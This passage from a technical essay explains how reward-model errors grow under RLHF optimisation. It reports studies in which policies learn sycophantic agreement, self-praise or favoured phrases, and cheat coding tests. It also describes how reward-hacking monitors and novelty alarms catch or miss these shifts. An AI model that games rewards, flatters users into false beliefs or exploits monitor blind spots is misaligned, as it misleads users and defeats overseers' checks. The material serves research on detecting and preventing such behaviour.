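| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

The reward models lost less than one point on new prompts and between 4 and 6 on responses from new models. The two tests are not quite comparable, because the researchers held out the new prompts at random from the same dataset, which left the prompt distribution unchanged, while the new responses came from different models. This setup resembles RLHF, where the prompts come from a fixed source and the policy changes, but it provides little evidence of how well the reward models would handle a new subject. Part of the loss on new responses may also have occurred because the four new models wrote answers that were closer in quality and so harder to rank.

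In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) held the prompts fixed and changed only the wording of the responses. They compared ordinary reward models with "implicit" ones, which score a response by how much more probable it is under a trained language model than under a reference model. Both kinds learned to score answers that agreed with a statement above answers that disagreed, and both reached perfect accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases of the same answers, the ordinary reward models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones ranked the correct answer higher only about 2 percent of the time. Implicit scores depend on the particular words, so training that raises the score of one answer can lower the score of another with the same meaning.

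The paraphrases were equally new to both kinds of reward model, so the text alone does not determine whether an unfamiliar response lowers accuracy. In more realistic tests, where the researchers used GPT-4.1 to reword or translate the responses, the ordinary reward models also lost accuracy, but less than the implicit ones. When the subject changed to mathematics or code, which changed both prompts and responses, the implicit models did as well as the ordinary ones or better.

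Most tests change more than one thing at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) evaluates reward models on datasets other than the one they trained on, and lists differences in prompt length, preferred-response length, how often the longer response is preferred, and the criteria behind the labels. One of its safety datasets compares safer with less safe responses, while another applies several standards of responsible AI. The paper concludes that the loss of accuracy can't be attributed to any single factor. If the criteria differ, the same pair can deserve different labels in the two datasets, so the loss is not purely due to covariate shift.

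### Support and density

A pair may also count as in-distribution merely because the base policy could have produced it. This criterion excludes almost nothing, because a language model gives hardly any response a probability of zero. The KL-regularised optimum only rescales the base policy's probabilities, so optimisation changes the density over possible responses but never makes an impossible response possible, however strong the optimisation pressure.

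Best-of-N selection has a more useful limit, since it multiplies the probability of any response by at most N, however high its score. The system can only return a response that appears among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times the response's probability in a single draw. The same limit applies to any class of responses. If one answer in a million cites a certain invented statute, at most 16 in a million will do so under best-of-16.

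The bound on KL divergence given earlier follows from the reweighting factor N·U^(N−1). If scores never tie, U takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often under the base policy. Averaging the logarithm of the factor over the selected responses gives

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence never exceeds this figure, for any prompt and any N. It can be far lower. If the invented statute outscores every other answer and all the others tie, best-of-16 raises its share from 0.1 to 1.6 percent, a shift of only 0.03 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a wider family of divergences, and at the extreme of that family its bound becomes log N, which is the cap of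 N on the probability ratio again.

Reinforcement learning has no such cap, even at the same KL divergence. Suppose the reward model badly overrates 1 percent of the base policy's responses to a prompt. Under best-of-16, these can make up at most 15 percent of the output, because only 15 percent of 16-response draws contain at least one of them. An unrestricted policy with the same KL divergence of 1.8 nats could raise them to about 55 percent. This is one more reason not to compare KL values across methods.

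All these limits measure distance from the base policy, not from the reward model's training data. Developers often take the two from different places. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, optimised a Llama model from Meta against a published Skywork reward model, using prompts from a third source, UltraFeedback. Even when the same developer builds both, the base policy may have changed since the raters saw its answers, and a finite set of comparisons misses whatever was rare at the time. If the base policy writes a fifth of its answers in a format that the comparisons never contained, those answers are outside the reward model's training distribution before optimisation begins, when the KL divergence is still zero. A monitor has to use either the base policy or the training data as its reference. Some use the base policy's responses, as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable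 RLHF* (2025) does.

### Single responses and the whole stream

A policy can change a great deal without producing a single unusual pair. Suppose the base policy gives the tenant a confident, one-country answer 30 percent of the time and a careful answer otherwise, and optimisation doubles the confident share to 60 percent. The base policy already gave this kind of answer often, so an alarm that checks responses one by one and flags those rarer than one in a hundred will not go off.

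The change is easy to see in the stream as a whole. Among 100 answers from the base policy, the expected number of confident ones is 30, with a standard deviation of 4.6, so 60 is 6.5 standard deviations too many. Smaller changes in the mixture take more answers to detect. A shift from 30 to 33 percent is too small to distinguish from noise in 100 answers, but in 10,000 it is also about 6.5 standard deviations.

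Monitoring the whole stream of responses can miss individual failures. One forty-page memorandum with invented cases among 10,000 answers hardly moves any average, and only a check on single responses will find it. Changes in the prompts can also look like changes in the policy. Suppose legal answers average 400 words and all others 200, and legal questions grow from 10 to 20 percent of traffic. The average answer then lengthens from 220 to 240 words, though the policy has not changed. To attribute a shift to the policy, a monitor has to compare answers to similar prompts.

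Little has been published on monitoring the stream of inputs to a reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a policy in training gradually moves away from the reward model's training data, and advises engineers to track the distribution of scores and the rate of rejections. It also recommends collecting examples that earn an unusually high reward but do poorly on an independent check. The advice is sensible, but no experiment supports it. Scores are supposed to rise in training, so a shift in their distribution does not by itself indicate a problem.

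### What each definition allows one to conclude

| What matches the reference data | What one may conclude | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The prompts | Users are asking the kinds of question they asked before | The policy answers them in new ways |
| The prompts and the responses, checked separately | Neither the questions nor the answers are new in themselves | Answers go to the wrong questions |
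| The pair is within the base policy's support | Almost nothing, for a language model | Optimisation makes a very rare pair common |
| Each pair is common in the reward model's training data | The network had similar examples to learn from | The mixture moves towards pairs that the network overrates |
| The whole distribution of pairs | Average results from the reference data carry over | The labels behind those results are wrong |

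A developer can apply a test result to new comparisons only in the case in the last row. If a reward model agrees with its raters on 85 percent of held-out comparisons, and new comparisons come from the same distribution, it should agree with those raters on about 85 percent of the new ones. This assurance covers learning error but not errors in the raters' judgement, and it no longer holds once optimisation changes the policy. Any bias the raters share carries over to the new comparisons even when the distributions match perfectly.

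## How optimisation enlarges a label error among familiar responses

Optimisation can turn a mild bias that raters share into regular behaviour by the policy, even if every response stays familiar. Shapira and colleagues worked out how this happens for sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

Suppose the tenant now writes, "I'm fairly sure a landlord can never come in without notice." This is false where the tenant lives, because the law there allows entry without notice in an emergency. The base policy corrects the mistake in 80 percent of its answers and flatters the tenant by agreeing in the other 20 percent. Raters tend to prefer the flattering answers, and the reward model has learned to score every flattering answer one point higher than every correcting answer.

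At beta = 2, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the weight of each flattering answer by e², or 7.39, and leaves the weight of the others alone. Flattery then weighs 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 against 0.8 for correction, which gives it a 65 percent share. The KL divergence from the base policy is

$$0.649\,\ln\frac{0.649}{0.2}+0.351\,\ln\frac{0.351}{0.8}\approx 0.47\ \text{nats}$$

The base policy already flattered the tenant one time in five, so every flattering answer was typical. The only change is that each one is now about 3.2 times as probable. Even a policy that always flattered the tenant would be ln 5, or 1.6 nats, from the base policy, which is less than the ceiling for best-of-16.

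A one-point gap means that 73 percent of raters pick flattery. To see what milder biases do, let q be the share of raters who pick the flattering answer, and let s be the share of flattering answers under the policy. If the reward model fits the raters exactly, then

$$\frac{s_\beta}{1-s_\beta}=\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\beta}$$

so the optimisation pressure acts as an exponent on the raters' odds.

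| Raters who pick flattery | Flattery in the base policy | beta = 1 | beta = 2 | beta = 5 | beta = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 20% | 22% | 24% | 31% | 45% |
| 60% | 20% | 27% | 36% | 65% | 94% |
| 73% | 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The first row uses the 53-to-47 split from the earlier calculation about strained raters. At beta = 10, even that bias more than doubles the rate of flattery, with a KL divergence of only 0.16 nats.

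### The covariance result

Real answers of the same kind do not all score the same, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let g(x, y) record the behaviour of interest, for example 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. The change in its frequency is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\;e^{\beta \hat r}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

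The proof starts with the new average of g, which is the base policy's average of the product of g and exp(beta times reward), divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the base policy's average of exp(beta times reward). Subtracting the old average of g therefore leaves the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is a covariance, divided by Z(x). Both the covariance and Z(x) are calculated over the base policy's responses, so the whole shift depends on how the reward model scores responses that the base policy already gives.

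For a yes-or-no behaviour with base frequency p, the formula becomes p(1−p)(m₁−m₀)/Z(x), where m₁ is the average of exp(beta times reward) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over correcting answers. In the tenant's case this gives 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.39 / 2.28 = 0.45, a rise of 45 percentage points from 20 to 65 percent.

Shapira and colleagues note that the factor p(1−p) nearly removes the effect when the base policy is sure of its answer whatever the user believes. This is right at moderate pressure. If the base policy flattered the tenant only once in a thousand answers, the same gap at beta = 2 would raise flattery to just 0.7 percent. But a confident base policy only delays the error's rise, since the invented statute started out just as rare and reached 96 percent at beta = 10.

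Under weak pressure, exp(beta times reward) is close to 1 plus beta times reward, and the shift is approximately

$$\beta\,p(1-p)\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\text{mean score of agreeing answers}-\text{mean score of correcting answers}$$

So agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers score higher on average. At beta = 2, this approximation predicts 52 percent flattery in the tenant's case instead of the exact 65 percent, but it gets the direction of the change right.

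Strong pressure can reverse the direction in which agreement changes, because exponentials give great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 out of 100 correcting answers score 0 and the remaining one, an unusually clear explanation, scores 3. Starting from 20 percent, agreement rises to 36 percent at beta = 1, then falls to 27 percent at beta = 2 and 6 percent at beta = 3. Conversely, if a few agreeing answers score extremely high, agreement can become dominant even though its average score is lower. A trial run at low pressure therefore does not reliably predict the result of the full run.

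Best-of-N selection follows a similar formula, in which the shift is N times the covariance between the behaviour and U^(N−1), where U is again the share of base-policy responses that score no higher. In the tenant's case the flattering answers fill the top fifth of the ranking, so the system returns one whenever at least one is drawn. That happens 36 percent of the time with two draws, 67 percent with five and 97 percent with sixteen. Only the order of the scores matters, so a gap of 0.12 points would have the same effect as a gap of 1. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, and a small gap then has a smaller effect than a large one.

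### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers has to come from comparisons between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues therefore summarise the raters' choices on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1\,\text{agrees}}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\,\text{corrects}}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}\right]$$

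This mixed-pair bias statistic, B, is the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement. If the raters' choices all follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some set of scores, and the reward model has learned those scores perfectly, then B equals the gap Δ. In that case, a positive B means weak optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic.

B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs, because log-odds weight lopsided losses heavily. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are polite concessions that beat a correction 60 percent of the time, while one in ten endorses an absurd claim and wins only 1 percent of the time. Raters then pick the agreeing answer in 54 percent of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce agreement.

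In this example, however, once beta passes about 0.1, the policy has dropped enough of the absurd answers for polite concessions to become more common. If agreement starts at 20 percent, it reaches 34 percent at beta = 2 and 63 percent at beta = 5. If a behaviour has both popular and unpopular versions, we can infer little from a negative B about what happens at ordinary optimisation pressures.

B can also be misleading when no set of scores fits the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four responses, three of which form a cycle in which b beats d 98 percent of the time, d beats c 94 percent, and c beats b 64 percent. Here B is +0.32, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores put agreement slightly below correction, with a gap of −0.07. They also prove that if the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs differ from the raters' choices by ε on average, and all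 the probabilities lie between δ and 1−δ, the gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1−δ)). With an average error of 2 percentage points and δ = 0.1, B has to exceed 0.22 for this bound to guarantee a positive gap. A uniform 55-to-45 preference for agreement, for which B is 0.20, would fall just short.

The bias favours whichever side of an issue the user takes. Raters might prefer answers that agree with a tenant, whether the tenant overstates or understates the landlord's rights, so a dataset balanced between the two opinions would still teach the reward model to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, because a rater who shares the mistaken belief will see nothing wrong with an answer that repeats it.

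### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often agreement scores higher in practice. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they sampled 64 answers with the model instructed to support the user and 64 with it instructed to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models of roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

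The agreeing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, with similar rates for all three reward models. Because the correcting answers scored higher on most prompts, a reward model could have passed an overall test of whether it scores accurate answers higher while still rewarding flattery on a third of the prompts.

The researchers then sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from another language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one, as the theory predicts. That model was also more sycophantic after PPO training.

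The best-of-N result follows partly from the setup, because the reward models that measured the gap also picked the answers. It could still have turned out differently, since the answers came from a different language model and selection depends on the highest scores, not the averages. A more serious concern is that the two instructions changed the style of the answers as well as their content. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may therefore reflect a preference for an encouraging or assertive tone.

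The experiment also did not measure B, because no raters compared the answers. A small reward model may not know the answer to a trivia question, and so may fail to reward the correction its raters would have preferred. That would be a learning error, not a label error. The test supports the step from reward to behaviour, but does not show how much of the reward gap came from the labels.

The theory is also idealised, because it assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and optimisation that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues expect the same mechanism to operate in real systems, and cite OpenAI's account of a sycophantic GPT-4o update as consistent with it. They accept that limited data and model capacity could change the size of the effect.

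### Biases towards ordinary text

Some label errors push a policy towards responses that are even more typical than before. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier findings that annotators tend to prefer responses to which the base model assigns a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A perfectly estimated reward would retain this bias. Suppose it adds a · log π_base(y|x) to the intended reward. The KL-regularised optimum is then

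$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+a\beta}\;e^{\beta r^*(x,y)}$$

If the base policy gives two equally good answers in the ratio 60 to 40, the ratio becomes 69 to 31 when aβ = 1, and 88 to 12 when aβ = 4. The KL divergence grows while the responses become more conventional.

Formatting is another familiar feature that optimisation can multiply. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed all examples with lists from preference data, then added a few pairs of responses that differed only in whether they contained a list, with the list version labelled as better. Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred the list in 51 percent of test cases. When they made up 0.7 percent of the data, it preferred the list in 77.5 percent. The same quantity of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold text from 57.5 to 88 percent.

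The researchers then trained policies against the biased reward models. One round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without scoring each new response, increased the use of bold text and lists. PPO and repeated rounds of DPO, which both collect fresh responses from the policy as it changes, increased it further. One round of DPO on 20,000 pairs produced about as much bias as one round on 60,000, so repetition mattered more than the number of pairs.

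The exponential formula suggests that this may be because Zhang, Xiong and colleagues replaced the reference policy after each round of the repeated DPO runs. If every round reached its optimum at pressure beta, k rounds would multiply the original base probabilities by exp(k times beta times reward), the same as one round at k times the pressure. With 60 percent of raters in favour, one round at beta = 2 raises flattery from 20 to 36 percent, and three rounds raise it to 74 percent. A monitor that measured KL divergence from the latest reference policy would reset to zero after each round.

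### Known biases injected into an AI judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CheRRL in which the bias is known. One AI judge grades each response against a rubric, and a second checks for a particular feature. The policy trains on

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+\alpha\,b$$

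where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it does not. In the main experiments α was 0.5, on a scale where the clean score runs from 0 to 1. The bonus stands in for label error, since it consistently overvalues one feature. Training uses the judges' score directly, so no reward model can introduce a learning error of its own. The clean score is still only an estimate of quality, but when two of the researchers graded a sample by hand, their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average.

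The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on VerInstruct, which tests whether a response follows instructions, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. Each of the eight runs had one bias. The researchers counted reward hacking as starting at the training step when two measures had both passed a threshold: the gap between biased and clean scores, and the share of high-scoring responses with the favoured feature.

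| Bias | Favoured feature | Onset on VerInstruct | Onset on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Particular words or phrases | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Tone | Blessings and warm closing remarks | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Claims that the response is good | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Format | A fixed three-part structure | Step 301 | Not exploited |

In the six runs with an onset, the biased score kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The exploited features were often ordinary. With the lexical bias on HealthBench, the policy learned to end responses with phrases such as "feel free to ask". On VerInstruct, the same type of bias led to responses that used the word "empower" excessively, so an ordinary feature can become odd through repetition.

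The policies also did worse at their tasks than a policy trained with a clean judge. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the untrained model scored 31.7 and the model trained on the clean score reached 33.3, but the three exploiting models scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the clean run raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the self-praise run lowered it to 36.1. The lexical and tone runs ended slightly above the untrained model, at 44.4 and 43.2, so a developer who compared them only with that model would have concluded that training had worked.

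### What decides whether a bias is exploited

Wang, Hao and colleagues attribute the differences in timing to how each favoured feature related to response quality early in training. For the first 60 steps, they calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses and below 1 if it is more common in failures. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 and took more than 450 steps to spread. The lexical and tone biases had ratios between 0.91 and 1.09 and took at most 116 steps.

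This fits the covariance result. If responses with the feature tend to be worse, their lower clean scores cancel part of the bonus. A larger bonus should then make the onset earlier, and raising α from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the lexical onset on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70. The evidence for the odds ratio itself is thin. It rests mainly on six runs, and the ratio for the format bias on VerInstruct was 1.01 or 0.86 depending on whether the researchers counted 30 or 60 steps. They report no ratios for the two runs without exploitation, which would have been the hardest test of the explanation.

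They suggest that the features in those two runs were too rare for the policy to discover. The exponential formula reweights every possible response at once, but a training algorithm can only reinforce responses it has sampled. If a behaviour occurs in 1 percent of responses to a prompt, a batch of 64 responses to that prompt has only a 47 percent chance of containing it.

Coding experiments provide some evidence that discovery matters. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems in which the policy could cheat the tests. Policies that cheated more at the start did not always reach a 50 percent cheating rate sooner. Taking more samples per prompt could make them reach it sooner, and the order of the prompts and the learning rate also affected the timing. In one environment, the cheats that eventually dominated were much rarer at the start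 than other responses that passed only the visible tests. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model discovered a cheat through reinforcement learning alone and used it in up to 60 percent of responses. A 7-billion-parameter model cheated only after earlier fine-tuning, but then reached 96 percent. Cheating a test differs from pleasing a biased rater, but in both cases a policy may leave a flaw unexploited only because it has not found it yet.

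A policy also has to be able to produce the feature reliably. When Wang, Hao and colleagues directly asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded in at least 95 percent of attempts for the lexical, tone and self-praise biases, but in only 66 percent for the format bias. Consistent with this, the format bias spread slowly on VerInstruct, taking about 140 steps to grow from 20 to 30 percent prevalence whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

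Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy. In the tenant's case it is one point, which returns flattery to 20 percent. To apply the penalty, developers must already know that agreement is the problem and have a reliable way to detect it. Penalising one bias can also lead optimisation to exploit another. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length during reinforcement learning, the responses became shorter but more overconfident, and factual accuracy on open-ended questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy had stayed at their original levels.

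*BA-DPO* (2026) describes a similar displacement. Plain DPO on data with a formatting bias barely changed how often an 8-billion-parameter model used markdown, from 56.0 to 56.7 percent of the time. A method that penalised length, used at its published strength, cut answers to 138 tokens but raised markdown use to 70 percent. A bias with no visible effect may therefore emerge after developers fix a different one.

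### Finding the injected biases in training logs

The onset is known in CheRRL, so Wang, Hao and colleagues could test whether a monitor would find it. They built an AI agent that reads prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores from different stages of training, but not the separate clean scores or bonuses. The agent compares early responses with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what has changed, and measures how common the suspected feature is at intermediate steps. They compared this agent with the general coding agent Claude Code and with a simpler monitor that judged samples from each of 16 training steps separately.

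| Monitor | Runs with an alert | Total distance from the true onsets, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, two versions | 6 of 6 | 120 and 167 |
| Claude Code with four different language models | 6 of 6 | 198 to 420 |
| Separate judgements of each step | 3 of 6 | 217 over the three detected runs |
| Separate judgements, with scores visible | 3 of 6 | 300 over the three detected runs |

The step-by-step monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, in which the policy had learned to add friendly closings or self-praise. Each such response looks harmless on its own, and giving the monitors access to the score did not help. The agents found the change by comparing responses over time, although they did not always identify it correctly. One version of the specialised agent dated the onset of self-praise to within one step but described the cause as a formatting template.

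All six test runs contained reward hacking, so the experiment does not show how often the agents would raise a false alarm. A policy that is improving also changes its style as its score rises, and the agents could mistake such a run for an exploited bias.

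## Density and novelty alarms, and what they have caught

The agents that found the injected biases in CheRRL had to read and compare samples from a whole training run. Density and novelty alarms take less work. Most compute one number for a single response or comparison, and flag it if that number would be unusual in some reference distribution. Developers can also subtract the number from the reward as a penalty, and much of the evidence about these alarms comes from experiments that did this.

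The tenant with the mistaken belief about notice is a useful test case because optimisation at beta = 2 raises the share of flattering answers from 20 to 65 percent without producing any new kind of answer.

### The energy score

The simplest alarm is the energy score, which uses only the two reward scores. Its formula, given earlier, rearranges to

$$E=-\max(\hat r_A,\hat r_B)-\log\big(1+e^{-|\hat r_A-\hat r_B|}\big)$$

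The logarithm on the far right is at most 0.69, so the energy is roughly the negative of the higher of the two scores. A comparison with high energy counts as unusual. The formula contains no reference distribution, so developers have to set the threshold using comparisons they consider normal.

LeVine and colleagues chose the energy score because it requires neither the reward model's activations nor its training data, which developers do not always release. They preferred it to the reward model's confidence because it had done better on nearly all benchmarks for detecting unusual inputs. But energy, unlike confidence, depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scores. If a retrained reward model scores every response 2 points lower, every energy rises by 2 and familiar comparisons may set off the alarm. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* advises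 developers to document and version thresholds and normalisation schemes together with the reward model, which is especially important for an energy alarm.

In the tests by LeVine and colleagues, the energy score detected translated text somewhat better than chance. In the tenant's case it moves in the wrong direction, making comparisons look more familiar as flattery spreads. If correcting answers score 0 and flattering answers score 1, the energy is −0.69 for two correcting answers, −1.31 for one of each and −1.69 for two flattering ones. The average over pairs drawn from the policy falls from −0.93 before optimisation to −1.40 afterwards. The energy will fall in any run that raises the scores, whether or not the answers deserve higher ones.

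### Distance in a latent space

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model around an information bottleneck. The network compresses the prompt and response into a short latent vector S and computes the score from S alone. Training maximises

$$I(S;\text{label})-\kappa\, I(\text{input};S\mid\text{label})$$

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The first term favours keeping whatever predicts the rater's choice, and the second penalises keeping anything else. In practice the network outputs a mean and a variance for each latent number and draws S from that normal distribution. The loss then adds κ times the KL divergence of this distribution from a standard normal one.

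Miao and colleagues tested the bottleneck in simulations with a known gold reward, as Gao and colleagues had done. When a policy was trained against an ordinary reward model, the learned reward rose late in training while the gold reward fell. With the bottleneck, both rewards kept rising, even after the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters. They also noticed that responses from overoptimised policies were outliers in the latent space.

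*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* turns that observation into a statistical test. The reference distribution consists of responses from the supervised model, which is the base policy before reinforcement learning. With μ and Σ as the mean and covariance of their latent vectors, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a new response is

$$D^2(s)=(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

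In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the supervised vectors follow a normal distribution in k dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The alarm flags a response if a supervised response would have less than a 1% chance of lying at least that far from the mean. For a vector of 128 numbers, one of the sizes used in the experiments, D² averages 128 and the threshold is about 168. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP, is the share of the policy's responses that the alarm flags.

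The threshold implies a false alarm rate of 1 percent on supervised responses, but the real rate may be higher because the researchers first discard supervised vectors outside a high-probability ellipsoid, to make the rest approximately normal. The discarded responses were also ordinary outputs of the supervised model.

The tests of the method covered 4 language models and 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked were consistently much further from the supervised responses than the others were. MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of excessive caution, or strayed far from the question. Flattery was not among these criteria, so a fluent answer that endorsed the tenant's mistake would have counted as normal.

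Some related evidence is circular. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), which does not concern the energy score, used GPT-4 to identify hacked responses in dialogue but InfoRM to identify them in summarisation. Because InfoRM is itself an alarm, another alarm's agreement with it on those summaries is not evidence that the summaries were bad.

Distance alone was not enough to find the conspicuous failures. In the latent space of an ordinary reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so the method depends on a space that leaves out most of the features that raters ignore. Even in InfoRM's space, Euclidean distance left hacked and normal responses overlapping heavily, and cosine distance barely separated them.

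Using the distance as a penalty on the reward improved training. GPT-4 compared two Llama2-7B policies on prompts that test for harmful answers, one trained with InfoRM and the other with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The InfoRM policy won 34.9 percent of comparisons and lost 28.4 percent. Adding the distance penalty raised its wins to 42.8 percent and reduced its losses to 16.1 percent. Stopping training when MOP rose also improved a policy trained on an ordinary reward model, which then did better than one trained with a KL penalty.

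The paper also derives a reason why distance should track error. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of latent features h, with estimated weights θ̂ and true weights θ*. If B bounds the squared error of the weights, measured using the covariance Σ, then

$$|\hat\theta^{\top}h-\theta^{*\top}h|\;\le\;\sqrt{B}\,\sqrt{h^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h}$$

so the possible error grows in proportion to the distance. (The working version measures distance from the mean of the supervised responses.) But the network estimates its weights from raters' choices, so θ* can only be the weights that explain those choices. The inequality limits the learning error and leaves the label error out.

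In the tenant's case, the bottleneck would keep information about flattery, because flattery predicts what raters choose. Suppose one of the 128 latent numbers is 1 for flattering answers and 0 for correcting ones, and the other 127 are unrelated to flattery. Among supervised responses, this number has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A flattering answer is therefore 2 standard deviations from the mean, which adds 4 to its squared distance, and the alarm's threshold is 168. The alarm would flag about 1.5 percent of flattering answers and 0.9 percent of correcting ones. As the flattering share rises from 20 to 65 percent, MOP rises only from 1.0 to 1.3 percent.

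### Prediction error

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure novelty by how badly a second network imitates the reward model. They freeze the reward model and take its activations at an intermediate layer, T(x, y), as a target. They then train a predictor P to reproduce the target on typical responses. On unfamiliar responses the predictor should do worse, so its error serves as a penalty:

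$$\hat r_{\text{caution}}(x,y)=\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\|^2$$

The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and the reward model was a small OpenAssistant model. The researchers trained the predictor on the policy's answers to training questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They applied best-of-N selection with N up to 512, and counted an answer as good only if it gave the correct result.

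| Test set | Selection by | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Reward with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| | Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Reward with penalty | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| | Penalty alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Reward with penalty | 18.5% | 11.0% |
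| | Penalty alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the caution penalty removed most of the decline at high N and also raised the best accuracy. The penalty also helped on MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics, and on BigBench-Hard, which consists largely of other reasoning problems, but selection on both worked better without the reward model. Even on GSM8K, the best setting gave the penalty four times the weight of the reward, after the researchers rescaled both to the same variance.

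Part of the gain came from the format of the answers. The prompt asked for the final number after a particular marker, and most typical answers complied. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, the penalty raised a short, correct answer with the marker from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that for easy problems the penalty mainly filters out badly formatted answers. This is an improvement if the format matters, but a simple program could check for the marker.

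The alarm's accuracy depends heavily on the target the predictor learns to imitate. When the researchers used features from a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent. Larger predictors cut the imitation error roughly in half, but the alarm was less accurate at N = 512, probably because the predictors also learned to imitate the target on unfamiliar answers.

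"Typical" here means sampled from the policy. Yu and colleagues use these samples as a proxy for the reward model's training data, so the alarm treats the policy's usual style as familiar even if the reward model never saw that style in training.

Their theory assumes that the learned and true rewards agree exactly along familiar directions in feature space and differ only along unfamiliar ones. Let ρ be the variance of the error divided by the variance of the true reward. Ordinary best-of-N gets 1/√(1+ρ) of the best achievable reward, or 71 percent when the two variances are equal. With a suitable penalty, the relative shortfall disappears as N grows. The theory predicts that the true reward of ordinary best-of-N still increases with N, so it explains a shortfall but not the decline in the experiments. It also assumes that there are no label errors among familiar responses.

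If the predictor had learned from 5,000 of the base policy's answers to tenants like this one, about 1,000 of them would have been flattering. That should be enough for it to imitate the reward model's features equally well on both kinds of answer. Both kinds then get the same penalty, and best-of-16 still returns a flattering answer 97 percent of the time. To remove the preference for flattery, the weighted penalty would have to be one point larger for flattering answers than for the others.

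### Disagreement and dropout

Another sign of unfamiliarity is disagreement among reward models. Developers train several of them on the same comparisons and compute

$$\hat r_{\text{ens}}(x,y)=\bar r(x,y)-\lambda\,u(x,y)$$

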